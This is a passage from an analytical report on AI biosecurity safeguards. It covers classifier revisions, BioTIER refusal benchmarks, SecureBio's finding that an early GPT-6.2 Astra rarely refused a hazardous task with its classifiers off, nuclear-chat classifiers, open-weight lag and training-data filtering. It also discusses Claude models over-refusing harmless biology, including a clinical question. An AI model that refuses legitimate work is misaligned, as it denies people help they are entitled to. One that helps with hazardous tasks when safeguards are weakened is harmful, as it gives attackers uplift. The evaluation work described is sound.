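Other users had worse interruptions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

The August 2026 revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic began by describing benign uses in more detail in the written rules. It also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. By then, flagged requests went to Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8, so users lost less from each remaining false positive.

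The revision mainly helped patients, students, clinicians and people whose work only touches on biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said this meant Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it did not report how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. Readers can't work out the miss rate from the 85% figure. In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce about 50,000 alarms to about 7,500, and those could include all 95 of the malicious requests caught before or none of them. Anthropic has good reason not to publish which topics get through most easily, but publishing an overall miss rate on a private test set would help an attacker very little.

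### What BioTIER measures

A benchmark that asks both dangerous and harmless questions makes it harder to hide one kind of mistake behind the other. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a project from SecureBio, use 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. They sort the prompts into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for everyone except vetted safety testers.
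- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts that a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified scientists.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts that a model should always answer. Some concern ordinary biology, and others are harmless questions close to a dangerous subject.

Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. Three other AI models decided by majority vote whether each answer contained the requested content. An answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer. The tests covered 52 models from ten developers, and the table shows a selection from the first round, which ended before the July repeats.

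| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The models that refused most of the hazardous prompts also refused more harmless prompts than the others did. Nearly all of these models were Anthropic's, and they were more likely than other companies' models to refuse both conceptual and practical questions. Most of the harmless prompts they refused were close to the boundary with hazardous ones, so a score of 76.3% doesn't mean that the model refused a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

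Refusals could hinder working scientists more than the right-hand column shows. More than a third of the "hazardous" prompts come from the middle tier, which BioTIER's own rules would open to verified researchers. A model gets credit for refusing a virologist's question in that tier, even though the virologist may have needed the answer.

Strict models also had a gap, with a single topic in the most dangerous tier accounting for 42–45% of the prompts that the four strictest wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic, which Marshall and colleagues sensibly did not name. The finding suggests that developers share assumptions about what is dangerous. Asking several companies to agree on a definition could spread such a gap further unless someone checks what the definition leaves out.

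The benchmark records whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful, so a high rate of answering doesn't show uplift. The tests also used single questions, without long conversations, other languages or deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, so a determined attacker might well succeed more often than the test prompts did. The 144 harmless prompts are too few to measure the small error rates that matter in real traffic, since a false-positive rate of 0.5% would amount to less than one prompt.

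### Changes after release

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models with the same prompts and grading. The refusal rate for hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. No model's score on harmless prompts changed by more than about two percentage points.

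SecureBio has since begun running the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly a month, Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of the hazardous prompts to refusing about 80%, and it answered slightly more of the harmless ones.

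Gemini and Opus 5.5 each improved on one kind of mistake without getting noticeably worse on the other. Gemini's refusals came from the model itself in May but almost entirely from an outside filter in July, so Google had probably added or tightened a classifier. These results are the best public evidence that better classifiers can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness, at least for questions near the boundary.

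Some safeguards still block many harmless requests. In July, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called excessive refusal a minority problem, since even the worst model answered about three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Opus 5.5, a newer model with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1, answered little more than half of them, even after its improvement.

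A system card usually describes safeguards at or just before launch, and developers don't have to announce later changes. Regulators and others who rely on a refusal rate from a few months earlier may therefore be using an outdated figure.

### A missing layer in GPT-6.2 Astra

Several layers of safeguards protect better than one only if each layer works. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 90% of those that get through. The system then answers 0.5% of dangerous requests, provided the two layers don't fail on the same ones. If the model refuses just 2%, the figure rises to 4.9%, and a test of the whole system might not reveal the difference.

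SecureBio found a similar weakness before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, when it tested an early version with the biology classifiers switched off. On one hazardous task, the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused all of them. The model sometimes substituted a harmless material and kept helping, but SecureBio thought that this help could still transfer to the dangerous version.

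After SecureBio reported this in its interim findings, OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November 2026. The updated version without classifiers refused every request on the task. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the problem would not have reached ordinary users unless someone also defeated the classifiers.

Trained refusals matter more when a developer deliberately removes the outer layer of safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind's verified users. The correction is good evidence that outside testing before release can work, but weaker evidence that the model would refuse other hazardous tasks, because the reported improvement was on the same task that exposed the problem.

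### The nuclear classifier

Dangerous requests may be easier to separate from ordinary research when they concern nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about these weapons, which it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's national laboratories.

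After testing Claude models for a year, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish work on nuclear weapons from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic couldn't show the agency its users' conversations, so the two tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

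The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. If h is the share that concerned weapons, then:

1 − 0.052 × h = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

Only about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300. Even with no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, seven times the rate in the invented biology example. The test therefore couldn't establish how many false alarms to expect in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

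Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless in a further step that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

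Dangerous requests are easier to separate from ordinary research in nuclear work than in biology, because a government agency already knows which details matter for a weapon and few people outside weapons laboratories need those details for their jobs. A vaccine developer, by contrast, may need the same method as an attacker. The separation is still imperfect in nuclear work, since reactor engineering and the nuclear fuel cycle also have military uses. The tool would not identify a spy who asked only a reactor engineer's questions, although Axios described it as able to tell a scientist from a spy.

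### Whether a classifier can be enough

In Anthropic's two cases involving toxins, its classifier let most of the work through by design. The rules were meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to cover research on new compounds. Anthropic concluded more generally that in such highly technical work, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

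A classifier can't tell an honest scientist from an attacker when both send the same request. More training examples wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

Real requests are seldom identical, though, and a long conversation can contain clues that a single question lacks. For example, the researcher who wanted the toxins' identities kept vague in official reports told the model so in writing. A system that reviews the whole project could notice this clue when a check on each message would miss it, but it still couldn't determine whether the researcher wanted secrecy to hide a weapon or to protect a patent.

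The conclusion also applies to only part of biology. A model doesn't need to verify a user's employer before explaining mitochondria, and Fable's revision and the results for Opus 5.5 suggest that classifiers can learn to allow many more harmless questions. Few honest people need step-by-step help with the most dangerous tasks, so blocking it for everyone does little harm. Anthropic's argument is convincing for the work in between, roughly BioTIER's middle tier, which includes much of professional virology and toxicology.

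For that work, Anthropic wants information about accounts and institutions, stored data that it can search for misuse, and trusted access. Anthropic runs a trusted access programme itself, so it has an interest in recommending one. But Marshall and colleagues independently recommend verified access for the same tier, though they acknowledge that users can share credentials and hide their intentions.

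Anthropic has less support for its claim that the cases show its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they are meant to cover. The bird flu researcher did end up with weaker models, which is a success. But Anthropic can describe only the cases it found, and the cases it missed are the most likely to be ones where a classifier failed.

### A common standard for safeguards

Outsiders can't compare safeguards if each company reports different things about them. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI in June, make seven recommendations to developers:

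1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, along with false positives on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since the public and vetted users may get different protection.
4. Specify how safeguards will become stronger as a model gives more uplift, even within one capability threshold.
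5. Explain how new findings lead to a reassessment.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's own restrictions.

The first recommendation would require companies to publish their performance on dangerous prompts alongside their false positives, which would have filled the gap in Anthropic's account of Fable's revision. The third would require the refusal results missing for GPT-Rosalind. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* repeated both requests in October 2026, which suggests that the June proposals were not yet normal practice. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is also developing ways to compare evaluations, including those of safeguards, across organisations and countries.

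Developers can train their models to do well on a shared benchmark, so SecureBio withheld some BioTIER prompts to detect this. Publishing detailed results on bypassing safeguards could also help attackers, so evaluators might have to share some details privately with regulators or other developers and publish only a summary.

Sudarshan and Righetti acknowledge that current tests focus on the model's own safeguards and mostly omit access controls and monitoring after release. They sketch questions about the whole system and suggest combining the answers into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of attacker. A regulator could use a level more easily than a dozen percentages, but the level should not replace the results for each layer. On SecureBio's hazardous task, for example, the early GPT-6.2 Astra would have earned a perfect score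 with its production safeguards on, although the underlying model refused almost nothing.

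## Whether limits hold when open-weight models exist

Classifiers, account checks and trusted access work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Critics therefore argue that restricting Claude or ChatGPT removes little risk if an attacker can download a model that gives similar help. They think r in the precautionary rule, the share of the risk that a restriction removes, is close to zero.

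SecureBio accepts much of this argument, even though it designs tests to improve such restrictions. It wrote in July 2026 that even the most robust safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. Users can switch models with little effort. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model in their tests, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388, though some of the answers may have been wrong.

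In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would stop attackers elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. Hall also reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

The objection that open-weight models make limits pointless is convincing for help those models already give, but it does not apply to help that only the newest closed models give. Its strength therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

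### The lag in biology

There appears to be no published estimate for late 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology, only figures from general tests or other fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put one leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The eight months is an overall figure from tests that included some research-level biology problems. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

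These figures differ partly because they come from different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen.

SecureBio also puts the lag at around four months, but cites no biology results for that figure. It could calculate one from biology results using its Bio Capabilities Index, launched in June 2026, which combines biology tests by the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The result would still depend on the choice of tests, because a task that every model passes makes the lag look like zero. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks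 are no longer informative and that recent gains are mostly on the hard ones.

An open-weight model that trails the best models by several months may still be very capable. In April 2026, SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its virology test, and the model scored 52%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. By November the best score was about 61%. If open-weight models trail by seven months in virology too, they now score about 52%.

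Restrictions on older abilities look weaker still. Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, which scores 143 on Epoch AI's general index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 152, a difference about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure biology, but it suggests that help at the level of Opus 4 is no longer scarce. Closed models are more likely to have a real lead in the expert-level abilities that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers.

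### Which open-weight developers test for biological risk

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because they largely lack the safeguards that a company can apply while running a model. The developer also has to test what the model could do after users modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, for example, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and judged that it still fell short of the company's High threshold.

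Meta published chemical and biological tests of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that it performed at or below the level of similar open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. This is good evidence that the release added little to what people could already download. But comparing a model only with recent releases can miss small increases in capability that add up over many releases, a problem OpenAI recognised with its own models.

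DeepSeek appears to have published no tests of its models for biological threats. Governments have tested some Chinese models, but CAISI focused on cyberattacks when it assessed Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, in July 2026. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, but only after its release.

### A clinical question that Opus 5.5 refused

Restrictions can also lead honest scientists to use open-weight models. In September 2026 the microbiologist Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models the same research question and published the results in *Asking open models about molecular biology*. Quick wanted to know how a soap-like substance breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, a step that helps laboratories remove human DNA and find the microbes. The models could search for papers and read them, and Quick graded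 their reports.

| Model | Score at high effort | Score at maximum effort | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tried | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tried | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75% | 85% | $0.61–0.99 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70% | 75% | $0.30–0.36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 70% | Not available | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60% | 85% | $0.04–0.05 |

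Constantinides and Quick concluded that, for a few pennies, the open-weight models had given answers as good as those from Opus, though they noted that this was a "single example". Their figures support a weaker conclusion. At the same effort setting, Opus 5 tied for the highest score. DeepSeek's score rose by 25 points between its two attempts, so a second attempt by any model might have changed the ranking. The only grader had also written the question. Kimi K3 cost more than a few pennies.

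The question was harmless, so the comparison can't show whether open-weight models would help an attacker as much as a closed model. It does show a false positive that protected nobody, since Anthropic's own Opus 5 answered the question. Opus 5.5 has since started answering more harmless questions, so it might now answer this one.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of restrictions reply that a limit can be worth having even if it works only until open-weight models catch up. Its value is then:

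Value of the delay = harm avoided during the lag + value of the defences people build because of it

In the earlier invented example, a restriction prevented $500 million of expected loss a year. If open-weight models match the restricted abilities after six months, the restriction prevents $250 million of that loss. The amount falls to about $167 million if they take four months and rises to about $333 million if they take eight.

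DNA suppliers might also use the restricted model to finish better order screening a year earlier than they otherwise would. If the screening removes a fifth of a risk valued at $1 billion a year, finishing early is worth another $200 million. That $200 million counts only if someone uses the time to finish the screening sooner.

The restriction's cost also depends on when it ends. In the same example, the restriction costs $200 million a year. If open-weight models catch up after four months and the developer then lifts the restriction, it costs about $67 million. Keeping it for the whole year costs the full $200 million, which is more than the $167 million of harm it prevents. The argument from delay therefore supports restricting each new model's most advanced abilities and relaxing the limits on older ones.

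Defenders can make the best use of the lag if they get the restricted model first, which is the purpose of programmes such as OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense. But a few months is a short time for most defensive work, and even more so for legislation. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls a bipartisan US biosecurity bill the most significant policy development of the period. The bill was introduced on 4 February 2026, and a four-month lag starting that day would have ended in early June.

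In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models, down from six to ten months in 2025. The institute warned that this gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The lag could grow if the main open-weight developers released less. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts think China may soon change its rules on such models.

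### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. A model that refuses dangerous questions may still contain the answers, which someone can extract by altering the model. If the model doesn't contain the answers, the user has to supply them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a two-stage filter. A program first searches every document for terms typical of hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain so few of these terms that they go straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checks the rest, removing those that look hazardous and keeping ordinary biology. The classifier adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

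The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. They then tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Because a model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by choosing the longest answer, they prepared versions that were harder to guess. On a version that hid the list of possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities outside biology.

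O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed at less than a tenth of this. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined group could do more training than they did. They think finding good training material would be harder, since the harmless dataset they used and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to make.

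Filtering works much less well if the model can get the information from an outside source. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully, and a model with web search could find such passages itself. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.

They suggest that a model with web search would give limited uplift in such cases, because a person could do the same search without the model. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for scattered information, which a model can help combine.

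A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it could train its model on filtered data and connect the model to a library of the removed material only for trusted users. Vaccine researchers would get the help they need, and anyone who got past the public version's safeguards would get less from it.

The experiment used 6.9-billion-parameter models, which were much weaker than the leading ones, and tested mainly factual knowledge. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related material that the filter left in. O'Brien and colleagues also report that several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but none has explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

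Developers also have to decide how much biology to remove. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the material in BioTIER's most dangerous tier, so that verified scientists can still get help with the middle tier.

### Data exclusion in biological AI tools

Developers of biological AI tools face the same choice with genetic sequences. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms. The institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include people, animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data. In the institute's tests, the model did poorly on those viruses. It could still handle bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and may be useful as medicines. The exclusion also denied scientists who study human viruses, including vaccine developers, a tool that might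 have helped them.

It is less clear how well such exclusions hold against people who train the model further. Wei et al. (2025) built BioRiskEval, a set of tests, to find out. In some cases further training quickly restored what the developers had tried to keep out, so the team doubts that filtering alone is enough. One possible reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that related organisms share many biological patterns, so a model can learn some of the relevant patterns from the sequences that remain.

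The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Some companies limit access to their design tools by offering them through a website and keeping the weights private. NTI warns that limited access may make it harder for outsiders to find out what these models can do.

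## What evaluators and scientists should publish

Outsiders can test open-weight models themselves, but for closed models they depend mostly on what developers and evaluators choose to publish. Some of what developers and evaluators know could help an attacker. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens and journalists who wrote about nuclear weapons faced the same problem before AI developers and evaluators did.

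### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (*Information Hazards*, 2011). A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without details, because a capable developer may only need to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many public facts are the most dangerous.

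The attention hazard weakens the argument that republishing information that is already public does no harm. An attacker has many options, and a warning about one of them shortens the search. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader said the enemy had prompted the group's interest in biological weapons, which fits this description. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His categories do not determine what anyone should publish, because he catalogued such harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

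Research on uplift can create all three hazards. Test questions about making a weapon, together with their marking scheme, are partly a set of instructions. An attacker who reads that models are especially good at one step learns where to ask for help. But if the evaluator keeps the test secret, nobody else can tell whether the questions were relevant or the marking was sound. A developer could then reassure the public with a test that measured the wrong thing, or alarm it with one that was too easy.

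Evaluators can avoid part of this dilemma by testing harmless substitutes. Active Site was able to describe its laboratory tasks and publish both groups' results because its participants worked with a harmless virus. Readers still have to judge how well the substitute represents the dangerous work, but they have the information to debate this.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the freelance writer Howard Morland had put together from public sources. The US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. Under this "born secret" doctrine, a writer can produce secret information by reasoning from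 public sources.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. He made a last-minute plea for the magazine to censor itself, according to a press report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop one faster. In AI evaluation terms, he expected possible uplift for states and little for individuals. He also weighed the serious damage to press freedom from wrongly stopping the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. Developers who restrict AI models as a precaution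 reason similarly.

The order blocked publication of the article for about six months. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, after officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information as the article, and the government dropped its case. On 1 October the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) without deciding the constitutional question.

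The magazine published the article in November. *The Secret That Exploded* (Today in Civil Liberties History) reports that independent experts said the article contained no secret to building a hydrogen bomb. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009) notes that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for decisions about classified information.

The government had a strong law and a sympathetic judge, but it still could not keep the information secret. An order against one magazine does not stop other people from reaching the same conclusions from the same sources, and the lawsuit encouraged them to try. Secrecy also made the government's claims harder to contest, because the magazine's lawyers could read secret filings but could not discuss them with its editors. This does not prove that the article was harmless, since a state that learned something useful from it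 would have had no reason to say so.

### The bird flu papers

Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret doctrine. A 1985 presidential directive made classification the way to restrict federally funded basic research for national security reasons, and left unclassified work open. In 2011, two unclassified studies of H5N1 bird flu were difficult to handle under this policy.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both. The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which changes in the virus would give warning of one. Details of those changes might also help someone make such a virus on purpose.

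The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, so the authors and journals would have to agree to the cuts. *Science* said its response would depend heavily on a government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

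The government never put such a plan into practice. Officials would have had to choose the recipients, many of them in other countries, and comply with export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board reversed its advice on 30 March, after the authors revised the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's. Members had heard more about how the details could help surveillance, and the revised papers were clearer about the dangers, including the fact that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication.

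Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The journals had held back the details for about six months, then published everything the board had wanted removed.

The board had new information when it reversed its decision, but it was also choosing between full publication and a form of restricted sharing that nobody had built, so the reversal was not simply a finding that the first decision was mistaken. The review also came only after the experiments were complete and people outside the two teams had seen drafts. Evaluators who plan to withhold part of an AI test can avoid these problems by arranging in advance who will receive that part.

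### What developers publish now

In system cards, developers usually report scores, some comparisons and their verdict, but keep most of the test questions private. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that the companies left out different details, many of them harmless to disclose.

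Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

In its system card, OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder standard version, so the easier format had hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI could have explained the format in one sentence, which would have warned readers without helping an attacker.

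For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Publishing the number of questions was still useful because readers need it to work out the margin of error, which for a score of 60% on 33 questions is about 17 percentage points either way.

Evaluators keep some questions private because they are dangerous to publish, and other, harmless ones because a developer could train a model on them. The unpublished RNA sequences in Anthropic's design tests are of the second kind. The two reasons are easy to confuse, but evaluators can safely release only the harmless questions after retiring a test.

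Developers also withhold whole passages. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". The report does publish the company's conclusions, including that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons is "low", "with substantial uncertainty". Readers can therefore hold Anthropic to its conclusions but cannot check all of the material behind them.

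Some information goes only to governments. Reed and colleagues note that several developers share details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. In nuclear work, classification rules largely prevent publication. Anthropic published the accuracy of its nuclear classifier but not the list of warning signs that US government specialists had supplied, so the public can check the arithmetic but has to trust the government about the list.

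### Anthropic's misuse cases

In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic withheld technical details of the biological cases and the names of the institutions and countries involved. It was much more open about cyberattacks, publishing attackers' aliases, web addresses and malware names. A security team can use a web address to block an attack. Details of a virology project would be more useful to someone who wanted to copy it than to defenders, and naming the laboratory could ruin scientists who had done nothing wrong.

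But the missing names also prevent outsiders from testing Anthropic's interpretation. They can't look up an unnamed institution's publications and funding, as Gregory Koblentz wanted to do. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, so some governments may be able to check, but the public doesn't know whether any did or what they concluded. An independent specialist could read the full files and publish an opinion without naming anyone.

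### STREAM: a standard for reports

The STREAM reporting standard of August 2025 is meant to make claims about chemical and biological tests of AI models checkable without spreading hazardous information. It has 28 criteria, and its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows it reports which threat a test concerns, how many questions the test has, how people or models marked the answers, which safeguards were on, and how well humans did. The developer also states which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test.

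Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer can leave out sensitive details and still get credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a national AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The report should also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous parts redacted. Even a heavily redacted example can show whether a test requires a single fact or a plan of many steps.

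No card that Reed and colleagues examined included a sample question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions. Counting criteria met at least partly, Gemini's card met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, while OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for its best-documented test. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The cards were published before STREAM, so the results show where reporting was weak, not whether companies broke a rule they had accepted.

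STREAM's first version covers question banks and similar benchmarks, but not human uplift trials or expert red-teaming, which now matter more in the closest decisions. It also assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get a full score for describing a poor test perfectly, although readers would then have enough information to see that the test was poor.

### AEF-1: a standard for outside evaluators

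AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of independent testing organisations), covers the evaluator's relationship with the developer. SecureBio, which helped write it, says that it follows the standard by asking for versions of a model without safeguards, disclosing what access and funding it received, and refusing payment that depends on the results. Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable.

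For biological hazards, SecureBio withholds material if it covers topics that BioTIER says a model should refuse, or if outside experts advise against publishing it. SecureBio states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some questions from everyone outside the organisation and giving developers only summary scores on its private tests, so that they can't train a model to answer particular questions.

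SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that this can work. On 2 December 2026, fifteen days after the model's release, SecureBio published its finding that an early version had rarely refused requests about one hazardous task. Readers learned how serious the failure was and that OpenAI had corrected it, but not how to carry out the task. The full technical report includes a review against AEF-1, though SecureBio conducted that review itself.

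The standard cannot force a developer to give an evaluator access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which often choose and pay the evaluators, and that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. A developer may refuse an evaluator access to its next model if the evaluator publishes an embarrassing result.

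*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts security measures such as company-managed devices and activity logs for evaluators who work inside a company, but warns that too much control over their notes can damage the assessment's credibility. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' private information poorly. For instance, if testers run secret questions on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them.

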